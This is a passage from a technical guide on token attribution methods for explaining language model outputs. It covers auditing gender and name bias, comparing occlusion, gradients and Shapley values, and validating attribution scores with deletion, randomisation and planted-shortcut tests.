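| LRP, equal split | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| LRP, overlap charged to "nurse" | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Occlusion correctly gives "nurse" a score of 0.2 in this sentence, because removing the word lowers the odds of "she" over "he" only from about 9 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1. But in sentences with no name, "nurse" moves the score by 1.0, which raises the chance of "she" from 50% to 73%. Those are the sentences in which the stereotype does harm, because nothing else in them indicates which pronoun to use. An auditor who saw only the 0.2 might wrongly conclude that the model hardly associates nursing with women.

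Integrated gradients and Shapley values do better, but their score of 0.6 is the average of 1.0 and 0.2 and doesn't describe either kind of sentence. Choosing another method doesn't fix this, because one number per token can't represent how tokens affect each other. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, which included occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP, can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly.

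Occlusion can give redundant cues a score of zero even when they affect the prediction. If a CV contains both "she" and "women's chess club", and either is enough to change a salary estimate, removing just one has no effect, so both score zero. Removing them together as well as separately solves this. For two cues, that means running four versions of the text, which takes little compute and shows the effect of each cue alone and of both together.

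### From vector dimensions to words

Gradient methods produce a score for each number in a token's embedding, so a single token may have thousands of scores. Software has to merge these into one score per token and then merge the token scores into word scores.

Summing a token's attribution values across the embedding dimensions keeps the sign and, for integrated gradients, completeness. The common alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, which also counts values that would cancel out in a sum. Suppose one token has the values +3.0 and −2.9 and another has +1.0 and +1.0. The second token has the larger sum (2.0 against 0.1), but the first has the larger norm (about 4.2 against 1.4).

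Taking the norm also hides the direction of a token's effect, so the score for "nurse" can't show whether the word pushed the model towards "she" or "he". Sarti and colleagues used the L2 norm in their gender-bias experiments, which is probably why the scores for the Dutch "zijn" had no signs. Norms work well for finding tokens worth investigating, but an audit of demographic terms nearly always needs the sign.

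Even when the sign is kept, it can be wrong. Ancona and colleagues found that on a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the class score. The sign of any important token is therefore worth confirming by removing the token and checking how the model's output changes.

Merging tokens into words raises a problem with names, because a common English name may be a single token, while a name that was rare in the training text may split into three or four. If the software adds up norms, which are never negative, the name with more tokens tends to get a higher score for that reason alone. If it averages them, the average can hide one influential token. Adding signed scores is safer because positive and negative scores can offset each other. For occupations with several tokens, Sarti and colleagues used only the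 first token's score, which is simple but ignores the rest of the term.

Scoring a phrase as a unit and giving every word in it the same score causes a different error. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows, for image patches, that this can credit a pixel with an effect it had no part in. Similarly, an analyst who removes "a caring nurse" as a unit shouldn't assign the phrase's score to "a".

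### What each level of access allows

With the full weights, an analyst can use any of these methods. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally release the weights, which rules out gradients, propagation and attention. An analyst can run the same prompt through an open model instead, but the closed model may behave differently.

Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME can be computed from log-probabilities alone. For a choice between two pronouns, the contrastive score is the same with logits or log-probabilities. However, a service may return log-probabilities only for the chosen token and a few alternatives. If "he" drops off that list when the analyst removes "Maria", the analyst can only put an upper limit on its probability. Explaining a whole answer is harder, because the service has to score the original answer after each change to the prompt, even if the model would now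 write something else. For this case, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* assumes access to logits for the entire vocabulary.

If the model returns only text, the analyst has to compare whole texts. Besides entailment, the same paper tests measures such as the similarity of the texts' embeddings. Some of its measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

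For a single word, an analyst can also sample the output many times and count the results. This works for large effects but takes too many samples for small ones. In the nurse sentence, removing "nurse" lowers the share of "she" from 90% to 88%, and the analyst would need about 2,000 samples of each version for that gap to reach twice its standard error. With the real cue, "Maria", removed, the hidden stereotype is easier to detect, because "nurse" then raises the share from 50% to 73% and about 35 samples of each version would be enough.

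### Software

Inseq, which produced the Dutch translation scores, is the library designed specifically for text generation. It offers gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, attention weights, occlusion and LIME, and can explain contrastive scores. It can include or leave out the generated prefix, and it merges dimensions, tokens and words in any order the user specifies. It also runs models with weights compressed to 8 bits to save memory. Sarti and colleagues saw minimal differences from full precision but checked only a few outputs by hand.

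*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application, built on Inseq, that applies plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Eighteen computer science students tried it and gave the attribution heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. The application also uses a second model to describe each heatmap. An automatic check confirmed 181 of 204 claims in these descriptions. About one in nine failed, which is a good reason to read the attribution scores as well as the descriptions.

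Captum is a general attribution library from which Inseq takes most of its methods. It is the better choice for building a custom analysis. Its version of LIME for generated text lets the user define the units to score, such as phrases or the fields of a form. This version explains the log-probability of the output, so it can't work with a service that returns only text, according to *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. The same paper found Captum's Shapley methods slow.

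The SHAP library specialises in Shapley values. To handle long prompts, it groups tokens into spans and gives each token in a span the same score. It can work with text-only services. SHAP's tutorial *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* applies it to GPT-2, using the prompt "I know many people who are Russian." and the output "They love their vodka!" With the prompt hidden, the score for "vodka" is −9.30. "Russian" adds 2.65, the other words each raise or lower the score slightly, and the total is −6.92. When other nationalities replace "Russian", "Italian" adds 0.78, "Greek" adds 0.16 and "American" subtracts 0.52. Because the scores have signs and a common starting point, a reader can compare the nationalities directly, which a map of norms wouldn't allow.

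### Methods designed for large generative models

Several recent methods try to improve on gradients without paying for Shapley values. Jacobian Scopes, by Liu and colleagues, stays close to the plain gradient. Let y be the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, and let J_t record how each of them responds to each number in the embedding of token t. The score is

A_t = ‖ vᵀ J_t ‖

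where v is a direction that the analyst chooses and the bars denote the L2 norm. If v is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of "she", the method explains that logit. Subtracting the vector for "he" would make it contrastive. The version for cases with no single right answer, called Fisher Scope, uses the direction in which a small change in y alters the whole probability distribution most.

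One backward pass scores every input token. The scores are norms, so they have no sign. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the forward pass. Liu and colleagues tested six models of up to 4 billion parameters on two datasets. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the best scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant but often small margin. On one model, removing the top-ranked tokens gave −1.32 for Fisher Scope and −1.28 for gradient times input, compared with −0.26 for random removal (lower is better).

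HETA combines three measurements:

A_i = M_i × (βS_i + γI_i)

M_i estimates how much information flows from token i to the output, based on attention weights and the size of the signals they carry. S_i measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, and is included to detect tokens that a flat gradient misses. I_i measures how far the output distribution shifts when the program masks the token. β and γ are weights, both 0.5 by default.

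As defined, S_i covers only a token's effect on its own gradient. In the nurse example, it would be zero for both words because f is linear in each, so it would miss the overlap between them. The masking term would still measure an effect for "nurse", but only with "Maria" present, so HETA does not avoid the problem of the hidden stereotype. All HETA scores are zero or positive.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it came first in every comparison of faithfulness, though its lead varied by measure. On GPT-J and one dataset, it scored 10.3 on a measure of how the output shifts under disturbance, while the next best method scored 2.05. On a standard deletion test with the same model and dataset, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT and 0.52 for integrated gradients.

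The method needs a lot of graphics memory. For GPT-J and inputs of 1,024 tokens, it used 53 GB, or 32 GB with approximations that slightly reduced accuracy. The running times are hard to rely on because the paper reports the same time, 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, for inputs of 512 and 1,024 tokens.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) carries the vector for the answer token back through the network to the input. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, every competing method became much less accurate on film reviews, where evidence of the writer's opinion is spread over many words. Biographies and CVs often spread their demographic signals in the same way, so a method's success at finding one decisive word is weak evidence that it would work on them.

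### Choosing a method

If the analyst already suspects particular words, the best approach is to run the model with every combination of them present or absent. Four words need only 16 forward passes, and the results show each word's effect with and without the others. This works at any level of access, though services that return only text require repeated sampling.

If the analyst doesn't know which words matter and the prompt is short, occlusion with a contrastive score is a good start. It is easy to explain, shows whether each word raises or lowers the score, and needs only log-probabilities. For prompts of thousands of tokens, a gradient method such as Jacobian Scopes or gradient times input can produce a shortlist, and occlusion can then check the top 20 or so tokens. AttnLRP is another way to produce the shortlist if available software supports the model.

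When the model's weights are unavailable, a long prompt should be scored in larger units first. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* scores sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases and words. For a prompt of 20 sentences with 25 words each, scoring every sentence and then the words of the top two takes about 70 altered prompts, compared with 500 for scoring every word. A sentence can get a low score at the first stage because its evidence also appears elsewhere in the prompt, and its words are then never scored. A demographic audit should therefore split every sentence that contains a demographic term, whatever its score.

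Integrated gradients and Shapley values are worth the extra computation when the scores must sum to the total change in the model's output, for example to measure what share of a salary difference came from the name. Shapley values are practical for about a dozen phrases, and integrated gradients for longer inputs, provided that the completeness gap (the error in that sum) is small.

When resources allow, it helps to run two methods that handle overlap between words differently, such as occlusion and integrated gradients. If they disagree sharply about a word, another word in the prompt may be hiding its effect. Removing both words together will show whether this is the case.

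## Testing the scores before relying on them

Attribution software always returns a ranking, even if the ranking has little to do with the model. The tests below start with those that take the least work, and a method that fails an early one usually isn't worth pursuing. None of them protects against a model trained to mislead attribution methods, and a method that passes them all may still be poor at detecting bias.

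### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes tokens from the input, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores, and records how quickly the output score falls. An insertion test starts with all eligible tokens removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output score should recover quickly.

The earlier sentence "Maria works as a nurse, and" had a contrastive score of 2.2 with both "Maria" and "nurse" present, 2.0 with only "Maria", 1.0 with only "nurse" and 0 with neither. This example assumes that the other four words have no effect. The table shows how the score changes as words are removed, and the last row averages over every possible order of removal.

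| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | Average over all 7 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria", "nurse", the rest | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| "nurse", "Maria", the rest | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Random | 2.2 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 1.23 |

A lower average is better here. The top two orders both easily beat random removal, although the one that starts with "nurse" has the two words reversed. Beating random order therefore shows that a method found the influential words, but it is weak evidence that the method ranked them correctly. In the insertion test, where higher is better, the averages are 1.86, 1.71 and 1.23.

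Insertion can also find the redundant cues that occlusion misses, because restoring just one of them to an otherwise empty CV produces the whole effect.

On a long prompt, removing one token at a time takes too many runs. *Tracing the Evidence* ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores, splits them into at most 20 groups of about equal size, and removes a group at a time, which takes at most 21 runs. With a contrastive score, a group may mix tokens that favoured the output with tokens that favoured the foil, and their effects can cancel. It is safer to test positive and negative tokens separately. Removing the positive tokens should lower the score, and removing the negative tokens should raise it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, likewise conclude that a method's accuracy about importance should be evaluated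 separately from its accuracy about direction.

When an attribution method passes a test, the result applies only to the setting tested. Nguyen argues that researchers should evaluate a method together with its setting, so a method that passes when tokens in the generated prefix can receive scores needs a new test when only prompt tokens can receive them.

The main weakness of these tests, as with occlusion, is that removing words leaves unnatural text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of BERT, an older language model, trained to classify the sentiment of single words. If an analyst replaces a word with a mask symbol, the model must still return a label even though it has never seen that symbol in this task, so the label depends on whatever tendencies the model already had. Many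 implementations replace tokens with a neutral baseline instead of deleting them, according to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), but this only keeps the length stable.

Comparing the results with removal in random order helps, since random removal damages the text too, but a method that favours verbs may break the grammar faster than a random order would. The test also favours occlusion if it removes tokens in the same way that occlusion does to get its scores. Running the test once with deletion and once with plausible replacement words partly addresses both problems.

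Comparisons between attribution methods must also remove the same amount of text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines a popular test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Methods with higher average scores keep more words, and the number of words kept can affect the result more than which words they are. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got 0.132 for preserving the model's output, while integrated gradients kept about 18 words and got 0.089.

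When the researchers made every method keep the same expected number of words, most methods preserved the output better than random scores did, but only when more than half the words remained. In the reverse test, which removes the high-scoring words, three established methods did slightly worse on average than random scores on one of the two main models. It's unclear whether the methods misordered the top words or the models needed more context to do the task. Either way, a published faithfulness figure means little without the figure for random scores for comparison.

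### Randomised weights

If an attribution map reflects what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), comparing maps before and after they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working down from the output layer. Maps made with plain gradients changed, but those made with guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

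Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but if they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop for integrated gradients on images.

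The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input, so bright pixels keep large scores whatever the weights are. The same probably happens with text, where a token with a large embedding may keep a large score even in an untrained model. An analyst who runs this test on a language model should therefore compare signed scores as well as absolute ones. The test requires access to the weights but no training.

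Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on shuffled labels, which the models could only memorise. Integrated gradients still traced the shape of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation. This version of the test requires training a second model, so it is practical mainly for small classifiers.

Passing the randomisation test proves little, because a method that assigned random numbers to tokens would also pass, since its map would be different every time. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task and data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that some similarity scores can stay deceptively high because structure from the input survives randomisation. The test is best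 for rejecting a method whose map hardly changes, after checking that the similarity measure isn't the cause.

### Planted shortcuts

Deletion and randomisation tests are indirect because nobody knows which tokens the model relied on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to rely on tokens the researchers had chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this method establishes which tokens the model relies on, which human annotations of the important words cannot do.

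They took three datasets for classifying film reviews or toxic comments and added examples containing special symbols, which made each dataset 20% larger. In the added examples, the symbols alone determined the label. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one symbol determines the label.
- Token in context: a symbol determines the label only if another particular symbol is also present.
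- Ordered pair: two symbols appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The researchers then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new examples in which only the symbols predicted the label, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

The test then checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted symbols highest. The table gives the share of these symbols that each method ranked first, for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two, for the other shortcuts. The results are for short film-review sentences, with BERT and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

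| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
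| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for one model was among the worst for the other. Small details mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT, taking the norm of the gradient found nearly every symbol, while averaging its components found fewer than half. Replacing the zero reference with a mask symbol raised integrated gradients from 0.29 to 0.71 on the single token, but increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

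A method that finds an easy shortcut can miss a harder one. On long film reviews, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but only 35% of the symbols when context mattered. An analyst using it to shortlist tokens in a long prompt should first test it on the same model.

These are old models doing two-way classification in English, and each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to current language models, but the same procedure can be used to test methods on them. An analyst with an open model for estimating salaries could fine-tune a copy on CVs in which "rowing club" always raises the salary, confirm that the copy has learned this, and see which methods rank the phrase highly. It would be wise to plant a weak shortcut too, such as one that raises the salary by 2%, because Bastings and colleagues planted rules that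 fully determined the answer, whereas the demographic effects in the CV experiments described earlier were often only a few per cent.

Planting a token also doesn't test whether a method can detect that something is missing. If a model gives a CV a lower score because the CV doesn't mention military service, there is no token to highlight. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared pairs of inputs that differed by a known change in sentiment, though they computed attribution scores for features inside a language model instead of for tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at locating added sentiment but only 0.520 at locating a deletion.

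### Preferences for certain positions and words

An attribution method may favour the start of a text or certain punctuation marks regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six methods for such preferences. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only periods and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and periods, and the third shuffled a fixed set of punctuation marks. No position or token could help predict the label, and the models performed at about chance level. Each method's top-scoring token should therefore have been spread evenly across the 20 positions over 1,000 test examples.

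The spread wasn't even. The researchers measured its distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. With ModernBERT and the periods and commas, plain gradients scored 0.66 because they strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and LIME 0.07. Integrated gradients instead chose periods more often than commas.

Uneven scores alone don't prove that the method is at fault. A model trained on random labels may respond most to the first token, in which case a map that highlights that token is correct. The researchers therefore compared methods on the same models and repeated the training with ten random seeds. A preference that comes from the model should appear under every method, while one that appears under only one method probably comes from that method. Both the model and the method seem to contribute. Plain gradients had the strongest position preference in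 most comparisons, and ModernBERT generally showed weaker position preferences than BERT and stronger preferences for particular tokens.

The second experiment used real sentences and a task that the models could do, which was detecting statements about causes. The classifiers scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. Kamp and colleagues joined three causal sentences and tested them in all six orders. If one sentence contains the strongest evidence, it should receive the top score wherever it appears, so each position should rank first a third of the time. BERT's maps slightly favoured the last sentence, especially when all three sentences were non-causal. These preferences were mostly much weaker than those with random labels, although results for three sentences aren't directly comparable with results for 20 tokens.

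This may explain an apparent conflict with the planted-shortcut results, where gradients did well on BERT. A strong cue can override a method's bias toward a position, but without one the bias determines which token ranks first. The two studies may also have combined the gradient values differently. An audit of a fair model resembles the random-label experiment, because the names in the CVs have little or no effect on the predictions but the method still ranks some token first. Deletion tests offer little protection in that case. In the random-label experiment, removing either the top token or all the others barely changed the predictions, whichever method ranked the tokens, so the tests didn't reveal the bias of plain gradients.

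The remedy is to move the demographic term. In this invented example, an analyst scores the name at the top of a CV and then at the end, and does the same with a neutral word, "Applicant". The analyst also measures how much the output changes when "Ryan" replaces "Emily".

| Position | Attribution to "Emily" | Attribution to "Applicant" | Change after swapping the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the CV | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
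| End of the CV | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When the name moves to the end, the score for "Emily" falls by two thirds and most of the score for "Applicant" disappears too, but swapping the name has the same effect as before. The drop in the score for "Emily" therefore comes from the method's bias toward the top of the page. If the swap had also had less effect at the end, the model itself would have been relying less on the name there. To check for bias toward particular words, the analyst can keep the position fixed and try several names from the same group, each with the same number of tokens.

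### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which the word "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method used.

Such conflicts are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between methods. The researchers also compared six methods on a classifier of news topics. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were the same and in the same position. In 86% of responses to conflicting explanations, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite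 method, or admitted they did not know what to do.

When two methods disagree, the analyst should first check that both use the same output score, eligible tokens and reference input, and that they merge dimensions into tokens in the same way. If they do, both may still be right, as occlusion and integrated gradients were about "nurse", so the analyst should then check whether overlap with another word explains the difference.

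When attribution methods disagree, the best reason to prefer one is how well it did on the planted-shortcut test on the same model. A majority vote is a much weaker reason. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods tended to agree with one another on text, but these methods share much of the same calculation, so three gradient maps shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. On BERT, a vote among gradient methods could have led to rejecting the gradient norm, the one that found nearly all the planted symbols.

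Some evidence supports distrusting outliers. In the random-label experiments, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference in all six comparisons. But those experiments had no real cue that an outlier could have found and the other methods missed. An unusual map is a good reason to test the disputed token directly, but the test is still worth running when the methods agree.

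### What a score cannot guarantee

Some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions about a model, even when the software works correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and Shapley values. Completeness is the adding-up rule described earlier. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

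Suppose a model estimates salary from years of experience alone, and the reference is zero years. Completeness requires the score for someone with ten years to equal the estimate at ten years minus the estimate at zero, say $30,000. The score is the same whether the estimate is still rising at ten years or peaked at eight and is now falling, so it can't show whether another year of experience would raise the estimate.

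The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the user wants to know how the output responds when one input changes near its current value, that the reference lies outside that range, and that the user sees only the attribution scores. The model can be any member of a family flexible enough to include functions made of joined straight pieces, as neural networks are. Under these conditions,

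specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing a model that has none. A rule guaranteed to catch 80% of real dependences can be guaranteed to clear at most 20% of innocent models, which is no better than guessing.

This result concerns guarantees across all such models. A method can still be right about a particular model, and most methods are right about linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in nearly every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the experiments used language models.

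The proof covers inputs that vary continuously, and the researchers say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent is a simpler case, but even there a complete method can mislead, as integrated gradients did when it overstated the effect of removing "nurse". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives another impossibility result: scores for individual inputs fail on very simple functions because a single group of inputs is correlated. Scoring the group as a unit avoids this problem, which is another reason to test related demographic cues together.

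The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to ask the model directly, by changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change too abruptly. For one input, the chance of detecting a real dependence after n random trials is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the input may move, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. Searching ten inputs at once takes roughly 20,000 runs for over 90%, because the dependence may appear only at particular combinations of values.

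Checking a named demographic term usually takes far fewer runs because there are few alternatives to test. Comparing "Emily" with "Ryan" in 100 CVs takes 200 runs if the service returns log-probabilities. This directly measures the effect of that swap on those CVs, and the analyst doesn't need to choose a reference input. The result doesn't cover other names or CVs, so the analyst has to choose both carefully.

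### Cues nobody suspected

You can query a model directly only about a feature you already suspect, and people often turn to attribution because they don't have one in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution helps in this situation. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made some of them rely on an irrelevant cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). Adding the cue to an image pushed these models to the associated answer more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the normal models.

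When an image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it, even for normal models that didn't rely on it. In the dog experiment, the similarity between the integrated-gradients map and the area of the tag was 0.79 for models that relied on the tag and 0.77 for models that didn't, on a scale where 1 means identical. On images without the tag, the maps didn't reliably show that anything was wrong with the model. The blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

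They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a model. Among participants who used a gradient-based map, the median rating for the defective models was 3, whether or not they had heard about possible irrelevant cues. The median was 2 only among people who knew about the cues and used a different kind of explanation, which measures reliance on a concept that the user names.

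More optimistically, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation, and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But a difference between the explanations of sound and defective models is most useful to someone who has a sound model for comparison, and auditors rarely have one.

The negative results are less worrying for an auditor who already suspects a particular term. To test first names, the auditor can choose texts that contain them and compute scores for the output the names might make more likely, as Adebayo and colleagues advise for visible cues. False alarms are still possible, so the auditor still has to swap the name to confirm a high score. Attribution can at least suggest cues that nobody has thought of. If "lacrosse" scores highly in dozens of CVs, the auditor can replace it with another sport and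 see whether the estimates change. A writing style is more like the blurred background because it is spread over hundreds of ordinary words, and the auditor may have no single token to replace.

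## Finding out why the model chose one word over another

Explaining a single unexpected word is the simplest use of token attribution, because there is only one output token to explain and the engineer usually knows what the model should have written. The engineer can also test an explanation directly by editing the input and rerunning the model.

### The procedure

1. Reproduce the error. Run the same version of the model on exactly the text that came before the unexpected word, including the system prompt, the template tokens and everything the model had already written.
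2. Record the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. If the wrong word had a probability of 10% and the right one 70%, the wrong word was an unlucky draw, and changing the sampling settings will help more than attribution.
3. Choose a foil, preferably from those ten tokens.
4. Compute signed contrastive scores for the prompt and the generated prefix.
5. Write down a hypothesis that names a token and predicts which way the logit difference will move when that token changes.
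6. Edit that token and nothing else.
7. Rerun the model and compare the new logit difference with the old one. Then make a similar edit to a token that shouldn't matter, to see how much the difference moves anyway.

It can be hard to tell which word in a long answer went wrong first. Tan and colleagues asked four language models to find the first wrong token in failed answers. On three benchmarks, at least two of the four models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%. Human annotators then checked the choices.

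To find a foil, they looked first at the failing model's ten most likely tokens, then at those of a larger model from the same family. If neither list had a suitable word, they chose one themselves. Small differences between reasonable foils may not matter much. When they tried three other token pairs for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same.

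Different kinds of foil produce different maps. Yin and Neubig took common words as targets and grouped 10,000 possible foils by how similar their maps were in GPT-2. For the target "black", other colours formed one group, while "Asian", "Italian" and similar adjectives formed another. The foil should therefore differ from the output only in what the model got wrong. If the model chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the foil should be the matching pronoun of the other gender.

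### Evidence for contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig introduced contrastive explanations for language models in 2022, using the earlier "barking" example. They tested the idea more widely on sentences where a grammatical rule determines the right word. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, "Katherine" is the reason to write "herself" rather than "himself".

The table shows how highly attribution scores rank the correct evidence among the preceding tokens for GPT-2. Each value is the average of 1 divided by the evidence's rank, so first place earns 1 and second place earns 0.5. The last column shows the averages for random scores.

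| Example | Evidence | Gradient times input, ordinary | Gradient times input, contrastive | Occlusion, ordinary | Occlusion, contrastive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help *herself* | Katherine | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| A sketch of lights *doesn't* appear | sketch | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Tracy praises those lucky *guys* | those | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
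| Phillip was lifting this *mouse* | this | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Contrastive scores did better in the first three rows and much worse in the last, where the evidence comes immediately before the word to explain. But ordinary gradient times input tends to give the preceding word a high score whatever it is. When an adjective separated the evidence from the noun, the method's result fell from 0.98 to 0.35, which is worse than random. Its success in the last row is therefore little indication that it can find evidence. The poor result for contrastive occlusion in that row is harder to dismiss, so it's worth editing the word just before an error even if it has a low score.

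These tests assume that the model relies on the word the grammar requires. If GPT-2 wrote "doesn't" for some other reason, a faithful map would score badly. The results therefore partly measure plausibility.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps helped people predict what GPT-2 would write. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words the model had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. With occlusion, they were right 63.1% of the time using the ordinary version and 64.6% using the contrastive one. Making the maps contrastive added about 1.5 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant.

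The students did worst when GPT-2 was wrong. They guessed correctly 48% of the time without an explanation and 52% with either contrastive map, while chance would give 50%. This suggests that a map alone does little to help people predict when a model will fail. It isn't a direct test of the procedure above, because an engineer who is debugging already knows what the model wrote.

### Following the difference through the layers

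*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, a method that traces a logit difference back through the network. Each layer adds to the values in a list of numbers at the last position in the text, and the model computes its logits from the final values. The logit difference is therefore the sum of the layers' contributions. ALTI-Logit divides each attention step's contribution among the positions it took information from.

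By the later layers, a position no longer represents only its own token, because earlier layers have mixed in information from others. ALTI-Logit estimates the proportions of this mixture and uses them to divide the contributions among the input tokens:

A_s = Σ_l Σ_j m_ljs × d_lj

Here d_lj is the amount position j adds to the logit difference in layer l, and m_ljs is the share of input token s in that position at the layer's input. In one of the paper's examples, two positions add 10 and 4 to a single logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The method doesn't assign the contributions of the MLP blocks, which process each position separately, to any input token, so the token scores don't add up to the whole difference.

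In "A report about the Impressionists has", ALTI-Logit correctly attributed GPT-2 Small's choice of "has" over "have" to the word "report". Occlusion and two gradient methods gave more weight to other words, and their results differed from one another. On sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", ALTI-Logit scored 0.95, the gradient norm 0.62 and occlusion 0.56 on the same ranking measure. But the gradient norm scored higher than ALTI-Logit, 0.75 to 0.50, on sentences such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses", where the verb calls for a person and not an object.

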